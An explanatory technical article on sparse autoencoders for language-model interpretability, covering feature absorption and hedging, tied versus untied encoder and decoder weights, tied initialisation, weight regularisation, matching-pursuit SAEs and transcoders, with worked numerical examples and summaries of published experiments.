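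Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. They could not apply the test beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text.

Someone who looked only at examples where latent 6510 fires would probably conclude that it detects words starting with S. Its failure to fire on some of those words does little harm, but a deception latent with similar exceptions could mislead a researcher who relied on it.

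### How absorption lowers the loss

Let $f_0$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $f_1$ the direction of a child feature, such as "short". The two directions are perpendicular and have length one, and the child feature never appears without the parent. The input to the SAE is therefore either $f_0$ alone or $f_0 + f_1$. The table compares two untied SAEs without biases that reconstruct both inputs exactly.

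| | Correct SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent's encoder | $f_0$ | $f_0 - f_1$ |
| Parent latent's decoder | $f_0$ | $f_0$ |
| Child latent's encoder | $f_1$ | $\sqrt{2}\,f_1$ |
| Child latent's decoder | $f_1$ | $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations on $f_0$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on $f_0 + f_1$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

When both features are present, absorption cuts the L1 from 2 to 1.41 and the L0 from 2 to 1. It doesn't make reconstruction worse, so the absorbing SAE has a lower training loss.

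Training can also reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a parent encoder of $f_0 - \delta f_1$ and a child decoder of $f_1 + \delta f_0$, and prove that reconstruction stays exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. As $\delta$ rises, the parent latent's activation on the combined input falls to $1 - \delta$. Their proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer, which overstates the reduction in the L1 penalty. With unit-length decoder vectors, the L1 penalty on the combined input is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

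The absorbing SAE needs a parent latent that detects with $f_0 - f_1$ and writes $f_0$. With untied weights, the encoder can detect "starts with S, but isn't *snake*" while the decoder writes "starts with S". Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote the absorption paper, suggested this explanation when asked how the S latent could avoid particular words.

A tied SAE can't do this. With the absorbing SAE's two decoder directions, its child latent fires at 0.71 when the parent feature appears alone, giving a squared error of 0.5. The correct directions are perpendicular, so a tied SAE that uses them makes no error.

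Tying still allows some mixtures. The directions $(f_0 - f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ are also perpendicular, so a tied SAE that uses them reconstructs both inputs exactly. Its L1 is 1.41 on each input, compared with 1 and 2 for the correct directions. The mixed pair therefore has the lower average L1 if the child appears in more than 41% of the inputs that contain the parent. A single word makes up far less than 41% of the words that start with S, so this exception matters mainly for children that very often appear with their parent.

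### Two descriptions of the same activations

The absorbing SAE's encoder directions exactly cancel the interference between its decoder directions, $f_0$ and $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, which have a dot product of 0.71. The encoder direction $f_0 - f_1$ has a dot product of 1 with the first decoder direction and 0 with the second, while $\sqrt{2}\,f_1$ has dot products of 0 and 1. The untied SAE would be right if the network had two overlapping features with these decoder directions and they never appeared together.

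We therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether an encoder is separating similar features or suppressing a general one. The alignment score doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it is 1 for both latents in both SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest that differences between encoder and decoder might help to detect absorption, but warn that such differences can have other causes. In their partial version of absorption, both latents fire on the combined input, their decoder directions overlap, and the parent's encoder direction is perpendicular to the child's decoder direction. Costa and Tolooshams found roughly this pattern in many pairs of latents in Pythia-160M, and it fits either explanation.

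In this simple case, we can't settle the question even by looking at the activations. The data contain two kinds of input, $f_0$ and $f_0 + f_1$. We can describe them as a parent feature that sometimes occurs with a child feature, or as two overlapping features that never occur together.

The earlier example of two features with an overlap of 0.6 has the same ambiguity. It assumed that the true directions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so a tied SAE that learned (1, 0) and (0, 1) was wrong. But suppose (1, 0) is a parent feature, (0, 1) is its child, and the second input contains 0.6 of the parent and 0.8 of the child. Then the tied SAE has found the true features, and the untied one has absorbed the parent.

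One way to decide is to check how the network uses the activation. Gemma's answer for "short" depends on the S component that latent 1085 supplies, which supports treating "starts with S" as a separate feature present in that word. Bricken and colleagues didn't run an equivalent test on their base64 latents. Those latents may also be a different case, because three specific latents replaced a single general one, instead of the general one surviving with unexplained exceptions. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting less of a problem. For example, they found one latent for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with an uppercase L, and both were easy to interpret.

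Absorption may explain only part of the angle between encoder and decoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports typical angles of 24° to 50°, depending on the SAE family, and attributes them to the different roles of encoders and decoders.

Absorbing one word requires a much smaller angle. If we take the probe's direction as the true S feature, the cosine of 0.12 implies that the S part of latent 1085's output is about an eighth as long as the rest. The S latent's encoder then has to tilt by only 7° for the latent to stay inactive on "short". Absorption also removes more of the L1, 0.94 for every unit of the parent's strength compared with 0.59 in the equal-strength example.

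A latent would need about 14 absorbed words like this one, with mutually perpendicular directions, to reach an angle of 24° between its encoder and decoder, and nearly 100 to reach 50°. A latent as general as "starts with S" might have that many exceptions, but most latents are probably too specific. Absorption can therefore be common without being the main cause of the typical angle. A latent can also have a serious gap in what it detects even if its encoder and decoder directions are almost the same.

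### Tying the weights in toy models

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up by the same research group, tested the explanation on artificial data. It used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features appeared independently, an untied SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could appear only with feature 0, the SAE absorbed feature 0.

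The post then relaxed the setup in two experiments. In one, the parent's strength varied with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the other, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The table shows how the untied SAE's latents responded when both features were present at strength 1.

| Data | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Child always with parent, fixed strengths | 0 | 1.42 |
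| Parent's strength varies | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Child sometimes alone, L1 coefficient 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Child sometimes alone, L1 coefficient 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 |

The second row shows partial absorption. A single latent writes the parent and child features in a fixed ratio, so it can't adjust when the parent's strength changes. The parent latent makes up the difference by firing weakly. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, no correction was needed, so the parent latent turned off.

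The last two rows show that a stronger sparsity penalty can turn mild absorption into complete absorption. With the higher penalty, the child latent fired at 0.70 when the child appeared alone. Since this latent writes roughly equal amounts of the parent and child features, it would have added about half of the parent to the reconstruction of an input that didn't contain the parent.

With tied weights, the SAE recovered all four features. A tied SAE also recovered the ten overlapping features in the post's nine-dimensional test, though its reconstruction was imperfect. An untied SAE trained on the same ten features still absorbed the parent feature.

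These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but their conditions favored tying. The SAE had exactly one latent per feature, and the child appeared in only 20% of the cases where the parent did, well below the 41% above which a mixed tied solution has the lower L1. The features were also perpendicular or nearly so.

With perpendicular features, a correct SAE loses nothing by having tied weights. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) assumes perpendicular features and proves that its theory can then treat any SAE whose latents each match a single feature as tied without loss of generality. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also uses a tied SAE in its theory of when training recovers the true features, and argues that using one vector as both "detector" and "reconstructor" makes the SAE easier to interpret.

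In the comments on the toy-model post, its author asked whether anyone knew of a pattern of features that an untied SAE would learn correctly and a tied one would not. One commenter knew of no specific example but said that toy models often have "too much symmetry and not enough complexity for untied weights to be useful".

The earlier pair of features with an overlap of 0.6 is such a pattern, if we accept them as the true features. The toy experiments could not show this advantage of untying because their features were spread as evenly as possible, without the clumps that Bricken and colleagues saw in a real model.

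### When there are too few latents

In December 2024 the group published further toy experiments in which the number of latents no longer matched the number of features. With four independent features and eight latents, a tied SAE learned the four features and the other latents died. An untied SAE used some of its spare latents to duplicate one feature and to represent a particular pair of features appearing together, even though those two features were independent.

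Tied SAEs did worse when they had too few latents. The researchers trained SAEs with five latents on 20 perpendicular features of different strengths and frequencies. With independent features, both kinds of SAE learned the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. They then made a weaker feature, number 12, appear whenever feature 5 or 7 did. The tied SAE's latents for features 5 and 7 each took on part of feature 12 and a small negative amount of the other's feature. The negative parts probably keep the SAE from adding too much of feature 12 when both latents fire.

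The mixed latents were still perpendicular to one another. Penalising overlap between latents would therefore not have removed the mixtures.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave this fault its name and traced it to the reconstruction error. Consider a tied SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features, where feature 2 appears only with feature 1. Let $p_1$ be the probability that feature 1 appears alone and $p_{12}$ the probability that both appear. If the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to feature 1, tilted towards feature 2, the expected squared error is

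$$p_1\sin^2\theta + p_{12}(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The correct latent has $\theta = 0$ and an error of $p_{12}$. But a small tilt improves the reconstruction of the combined input more than it harms that of feature 1 alone. The error is lowest where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_{12} = 0.1$, the best angle is about 17°, and the error falls from 0.10 to 0.07. For one of the paper's training runs, where the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.05, the formula predicts that the latent contains 0.24 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. That run trained an ordinary untied SAE, and the latent's encoder and decoder each contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

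Tying can't prevent hedging, because the encoder and decoder both tilt in the same direction. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help with parent and child features, since the mixed latent fires no more often than a correct one would. Hedging can also occur without a parent and child. If two features are negatively correlated, a latent for one can include a negative component of the other.

*Feature Hedging* also looked for the effect in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, after subtracting what random directions would give. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should contain less of a feature once it has its own latent. One new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the expected way fired on "rel",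 an HTML attribute used in such links.

Measured hedging was greatest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. If language models have more features than any practical SAE has latents, as *Feature Hedging* argues, some hedging is unavoidable with either tied or untied weights.

Adding latents to an untied SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from a parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. *Feature Hedging* uses these opposite effects to improve Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that each group has to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. The small inner groups protect general features from absorption but are prone to hedging. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner group's loss a weight of 0.25 made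 the two effects nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

### Whether a sparser code has better features

The commenter on the toy-model post who called untied weights a hack needed for sparsity also said that the features found with them are "mostly interpretable and useful". The commenter suggested that both kinds of SAE may use the wrong method to infer sparse features. The post's author replied that sparsity is only a proxy for finding the features that the model uses. A model surely tracks some properties that are often present, such as whether a word is a noun. If untied SAEs are sparser because they absorb such features, the extra sparsity makes them worse.

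Mencattini and colleagues give a way to quantify this. Under their assumptions, if each latent matches one feature, the average L0 plus the average squared error equals the average number of features present. In the toy data above, the parent and child contribute 0.25 and 0.05 to that number, so a correct SAE needs an average L0 of 0.30 to reconstruct both exactly. The absorbing SAE needs only 0.25. A correct SAE limited to 0.25 would have to omit the child, giving an error of 0.05. A comparison at equal L0 would therefore rank the absorbing SAE above the correct one.

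Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found a larger gap of this kind, caused by hedging. They generated data from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of only 5. They compared it with a correct SAE, which they built from the true features with tied weights and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, even though the trained SAE's latents mixed features that tended to occur together.

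In the experiments on Pythia and Gemma where tied SAEs reconstructed less accurately at the same L0, some of the untied SAEs' lead could therefore come from absorption and some from better separation of similar features. We can't tell the two apart from reconstruction error. The toy results also don't show that the tied SAEs had better features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's trained SAE learned mixed features because its L0 was too low, and a tied SAE with too low an L0 could also hedge. Too high an L0 led to mixed features as well.

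Interpretability scores may not show whether a free encoder distorts the features it detects. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes results for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens at several levels of sparsity. As the L0 fell from 1,924 to 107, the automated interpretability score rose from 0.69 to 0.84. Over the same range, a score that is 1 when no absorption is detected fell from 0.79 to 0.48. The sparsest SAE therefore had the most easily described latents but also the most absorption.

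One likely reason is that a latent can be easy to describe even if it misses some of the inputs that fit the description. Someone who finds untied latents "mostly interpretable" may be right about the examples they see but not notice the exceptions. Mencattini and colleagues also question these scores on theoretical grounds. They derived conditions that a good measure of mixed features should meet and tested existing measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly passed, and automated interpretability did worse than much simpler measures.

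### Tests on language models

In the December 2024 experiments, the group also trained tied SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, and reported that these still seemed to show absorption or something similar. They gave no absorption rates and no comparison with untied SAEs, so we don't know whether tying reduced the problem. Hedging could explain what they saw, since an SAE for Gemma probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

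Their tied SAEs also had an encoder bias fixed at zero, unlike the SAE of Cunningham and colleagues, so they couldn't use the bias to offset interference. They relied instead on the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a number to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A threshold can zero out a latent whose input is only weak interference, but it can't correct the value of an active latent. Some of the remaining problems could therefore come from the missing bias.

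No published test seems to measure absorption in tied and untied SAEs trained side by side on a language model. Brzozowski and Chung's comparison comes closest, but its results for tying concern reconstruction and dead latents.

Recent work on absorption has mostly tried other remedies. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that encourages an SAE to activate the same latents consistently across a batch of inputs. It reports less absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. If these results hold up, researchers can reduce absorption without giving up a separate encoder.

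Another response is to accept absorption and look for it afterwards. One commenter on the toy-model post argued that absorption is dangerous only when researchers don't know it is happening. Another suggested listing the inputs that have the largest dot products with a latent's encoder direction and comparing them with the same list for its decoder direction. This works in the parent and child example because the parent's decoder direction has a dot product of 1 with the combined input, while its encoder direction has a dot product of 0. But an encoder that correctly ignores a similar feature produces the same kind of discrepancy, so each one would still need a test like the one on "short".

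A direct comparison of tied and untied SAEs would have to match their L0s, because absorption rates fall as L0 rises. It would also need a measure of hedging, because the original absorption test counts only words on which the main latents do not activate at all. A tied SAE that mixed "starts with S" into many of its latents could score well on that test and still have no latent that represents the feature cleanly.

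## Compromises between tied and untied weights

Few SAEs now keep their encoder and decoder weights tied throughout training. Mendoza-Smith's expander SAEs (2026) are an exception. Many SAEs instead use tied initialisation, in which the encoder and decoder match only at the start of training.

### Why a tied start helps

Take a single latent with decoder direction (1, 0) and no bias, and two inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Without the latent, the squared errors on the two inputs add up to 4.

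Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an encoder direction chosen independently of the decoder might be (0, 1). The latent then fires at 1 on both inputs and adds (1, 0) to both reconstructions. This reduces the error on the first input but increases it by more on the second, so the total error rises to 6. If the encoder direction instead matches the decoder direction, (1, 0), the latent fires only on the first input and the total error falls to 3.

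More generally, let $r$ be the part of the input that the SAE has not yet reconstructed. A latent that fires at strength $f$ and has a unit-length decoder direction $d$ changes the squared error by

$$-2f\,(d \cdot r) + f^2.$$

At the start of training, the SAE has reconstructed very little, so $r$ is close to the input $x$. A latent with matching encoder and decoder directions and no bias fires only when $d \cdot x$ is positive, so a small activation always reduces the error. If the directions are unrelated, $d \cdot x$ is negative about as often as it is positive. The first term then averages to roughly zero, and the second only adds to the error.

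Gradient descent can either repair a mismatched latent or kill it. In the example, the second input pushes the encoder direction along (1, −1) and the bias down. With a step size of 0.1, the encoder direction becomes (0.4, 0.6) and the bias −0.4. This is an improvement, because the latent fires at 0.6 on the first input and no longer fires on the second. With a step size of 0.3, the encoder direction becomes (1.2, −0.2), close to where it should be, but the bias drops to −1.2, so the latent fires on neither input and gets no further gradient. The latent that started with matching directions gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, because it already fires at the best strength.

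In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input, latents compete, because those not selected get no gradient from that input. If the encoder and decoder weights start out tied and the encoder vectors have equal length, the latents selected at the start of training are those whose decoder directions best match the input.

### What OpenAI measured

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, counts a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. In SAEs with about two million latents, trained on GPT-2 Small with $k = 32$, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With tied initialisation, the auxiliary loss, or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell. The auxiliary loss trains the dead latents with the largest readings, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct what the SAE failed to reconstruct. This adds about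 10% to training compute.

OpenAI used both methods to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of the latents were dead. OpenAI compared this with an earlier Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The two SAEs differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of tied initialisation alone.

The improvement in reconstruction reported earlier seems to come from matching the encoder and decoder directions. OpenAI also tried scaling the encoder vectors so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs. This made no difference when the directions matched and hurt slightly when they didn't.

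Neither tied initialisation nor the auxiliary loss eliminates dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on large sets of artificial features, dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 despite an auxiliary loss. Many still fired, but too rarely to count as live. According to the paper, this is a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

### How common a tied start is

There seems to be no count of how many SAEs start with tied weights, but examples are easy to find. Anthropic described the practice at about the same time as OpenAI. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* calls it common and notes that it is a default in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks and implementations. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) used much the same setup as OpenAI: a randomly initialised encoder, a decoder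 that starts as the encoder's normalised transpose, and an auxiliary loss for up to 256 dead latents.

*SAE-RNA* (2025), which applies SAEs to a language model for RNA sequences, instead initializes the encoder and decoder with two different standard random schemes, so their directions start out unrelated.

### Penalising the size of the weights

A tied start doesn't stop the two matrices from drifting apart later. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a term to the loss that discourages large weights:

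$$\lambda_w\big(\|W_e\|_2^2 + \|W_d\|_2^2\big).$$

Each squared norm is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If every decoder direction has length one, the second norm is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. Although the penalty includes no direct comparison of the two matrices, it can still move encoder directions closer to their decoder directions, because an encoder direction tilted away from its decoder direction has to be longer, as explained earlier.

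On images of handwritten digits, the penalty made SAEs trained from different random seeds more similar when they also had tied initialisation and unit-length decoder directions. The share of live latents that passed the strict matching test described earlier rose from 1.7% to 22.5%. With untied initialisation, it reached only 2.9%.

The language-model experiments used SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, all of which started with tied weights. The paper counts a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. The counts of live latents and the steering results below are for $k = 40$.

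| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live latents shared across seeds | under 2% | about 35% |
| Approximate number shared | under 330 | 600 |
| Successful steering trials | 6.3% | 13.0% |

The shared fraction rises more than tenfold, mostly because there are fewer live latents. The number of shared latents, calculated from the first two rows, roughly doubles.

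The 13.0% steering success rate needs a similar correction, because it leaves out the 115 sampled latents that had no valid description. Counting all their trials as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%, not much above the 6.3% without the penalty.

According to the paper, an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would probably learn similar features. If so, researchers could get most of the penalty's benefit by choosing a smaller dictionary, and little of that benefit would come from agreement between the encoder and decoder.

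### Fixing the dot product

Brzozowski and Chung link the two directions more directly. Their constraint, which improved reconstruction and left more latents working, requires each encoder direction to have a dot product of exactly 1 with its decoder direction. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$, from which the SAE computes the encoder direction:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i.$$

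The second term replaces the part of $a_i$ along $d_i$ with the amount needed to make the dot product 1. If $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.2, -0.75)$, then $e_i = (1, -0.75)$, the encoder direction that cancelled interference in the earlier example of two overlapping features. A tied SAE with unit-length directions also satisfies the constraint, but its encoder direction must match its decoder direction, whereas here the two can differ by any angle below 90°. The constraint removes only one of the encoder direction's $n$ degrees of freedom and has no coefficient to tune.

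The constraint prevents a latent from detecting one thing and writing something unrelated. It still allows feature absorption, since the absorbing SAE in the previous section satisfies it.

### Two untested proposals

Tying the weights stopped absorption in toy models, but the researchers who showed this expected tied SAEs to reconstruct real activations less accurately. To remedy this, they suggested either adding a loss term that keeps the encoder and decoder similar but allows small differences, or training the encoder alone in a second run. Neither remedy seems to have a published test on a language model.

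The loss term could discourage useful differences between the encoder and decoder more than harmful ones. Suppose the penalty for each latent is 1 minus the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions. Absorbing the word "short" tilts the "starts with S" encoder by only about 7°, for a penalty of 0.007. Cancelling interference between two features with an overlap of 0.6 requires a cosine of 0.8, for a penalty of 0.2, which is nearly 27 times as large. A penalty weak enough to allow this useful tilt might therefore barely affect the absorption of single words. The result of training also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so it can only be determined by experiment.

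Retraining the encoder with the decoder frozen looks more promising, at least in theory. Suppose tied training has found the correct perpendicular directions for a parent feature and its child. If the new encoder turns off the parent latent when both features are present at strength 1, the L1 norm falls by 1, but the squared error rises from 0 to 1. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the total loss rises by 0.9. Absorption lowers the loss only when the child's decoder direction can shift to include part of the parent's, and a frozen decoder prevents this.

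A new encoder still can't correct decoder directions that tied training got wrong. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a more limited second stage on untied SAEs. They froze the encoder and decoder directions and retrained only a scale and a bias for each latent. This improved the SAEs a little, but they performed well below the group's Gated SAE.

### Sharing weights inside the encoder

The Gated SAE shares weights between the two parts of its encoder. The gate decides whether each latent is active, and the magnitude part decides how strongly:

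$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_g(x - b_d) + b_g > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x - b_d) + b_m\big).$$

The first factor is 1 or 0 for each latent, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Applying the L1 penalty to the gate lets the SAE estimate strengths without the shrinkage the penalty causes. Two full encoder matrices would increase the total number of weights by half, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues make each row of $W_m$ a positive multiple of the corresponding row of $W_g$, which gives each latent one encoder direction at two different scales.

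They tested more and less sharing on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. Using fully separate matrices and forcing the two scales to be equal both did slightly worse. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a variant whose latents can be negative or positive. This variant explained 71.9% of the variance when each latent shared one threshold and one scale, compared with 71.7% when they were separate.

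These results aren't evidence for or against tying the encoder and decoder weights, because the gate and the magnitude part both read the activation. The same interference affects both, so a direction that is good for detecting a feature is probably good for measuring it too. The decoder reconstructs the activation, so its best direction can differ from theirs.

### Reading with the dictionary, one latent at a time

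Some SAEs have no separate encoder matrix. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built one around matching pursuit, a classical search that uses only the dictionary. Their MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, like the orthogonal matching pursuit that Mendoza-Smith used, but it doesn't refit the latents it has already chosen. In each round, it takes the dot product of the chosen latent's dictionary vector with what remains of the input, adds the result to that latent's activation, and subtracts the corresponding contribution from the remainder.

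In the first round, an MP-SAE computes the same projections as a tied encoder without an encoder bias. It differs from the tied encoder because it then subtracts the chosen latent's contribution before the next round. In the example of two features with an overlap of 0.6, when only feature 1 is present, a tied SAE gives latent 1 a value of 1 and latent 2 a value of 0.6. The MP-SAE picks latent 1 and subtracts its direction, which leaves nothing to activate latent 2.

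However, the search assigns the wrong strengths when both features are present at strength 1. Both latents start with a reading of 1.6. If the search picks latent 1 first, latent 2 gets only 0.64. The tilted encoder of an untied SAE reads both strengths correctly, and the refitting in orthogonal matching pursuit also avoids the error.

With 1,000 latents, the MP-SAE reconstructed images of handwritten digits better than four kinds of untied SAE at every sparsity level tested, even though it had about half as many weights. With 10 active latents, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found the same reconstruction advantage on activations from four vision models, but has only preliminary results for language models.

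That paper also tested SAEs on 20 artificial features, some of which were parents with three children each. An ordinary ReLU SAE absorbed parent features into their children. The MP-SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the overlaps between siblings, as long as those overlaps were not too large. On the vision models, the MP-SAE's decoder directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary than those of ordinary SAEs, but the directions it used for a given input overlapped less.

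Sharing directions between detection and reconstruction need not make reconstruction worse than in an untied SAE. A tied SAE is at a disadvantage because it computes every latent's activation at once, before subtracting anything. An MP-SAE avoids this but is slower, because with 10 active latents it needs 10 rounds of dot products where an ordinary encoder needs one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* doesn't present the design as better in general, and warns that a greedy search can miss the best combination of latents and may handle heavy noise poorly.

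### Transcoders

A transcoder looks like an SAE but has a different target. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) + b_d.$$

Researchers use transcoders to describe what an MLP block computes, while an SAE describes only what an activation contains. A transcoder latent might detect a landmark's name in the block's input and add a direction representing the landmark's city to the output. There is no reason for the latent's encoder and decoder directions to match, even though both vectors have as many entries as the residual stream.

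The derivation of the tied encoder also doesn't apply to transcoders. Starting from $z = 0$, the first gradient descent step on the squared error $\|y - W_d z\|_2^2$ with respect to the code $z$ is proportional to $W_d^{\mathsf T}y$. A transcoder's encoder receives $x$, not $y$, so it can't compute this step, and the derivation gives no reason to use the decoder's transpose even as a starting point.
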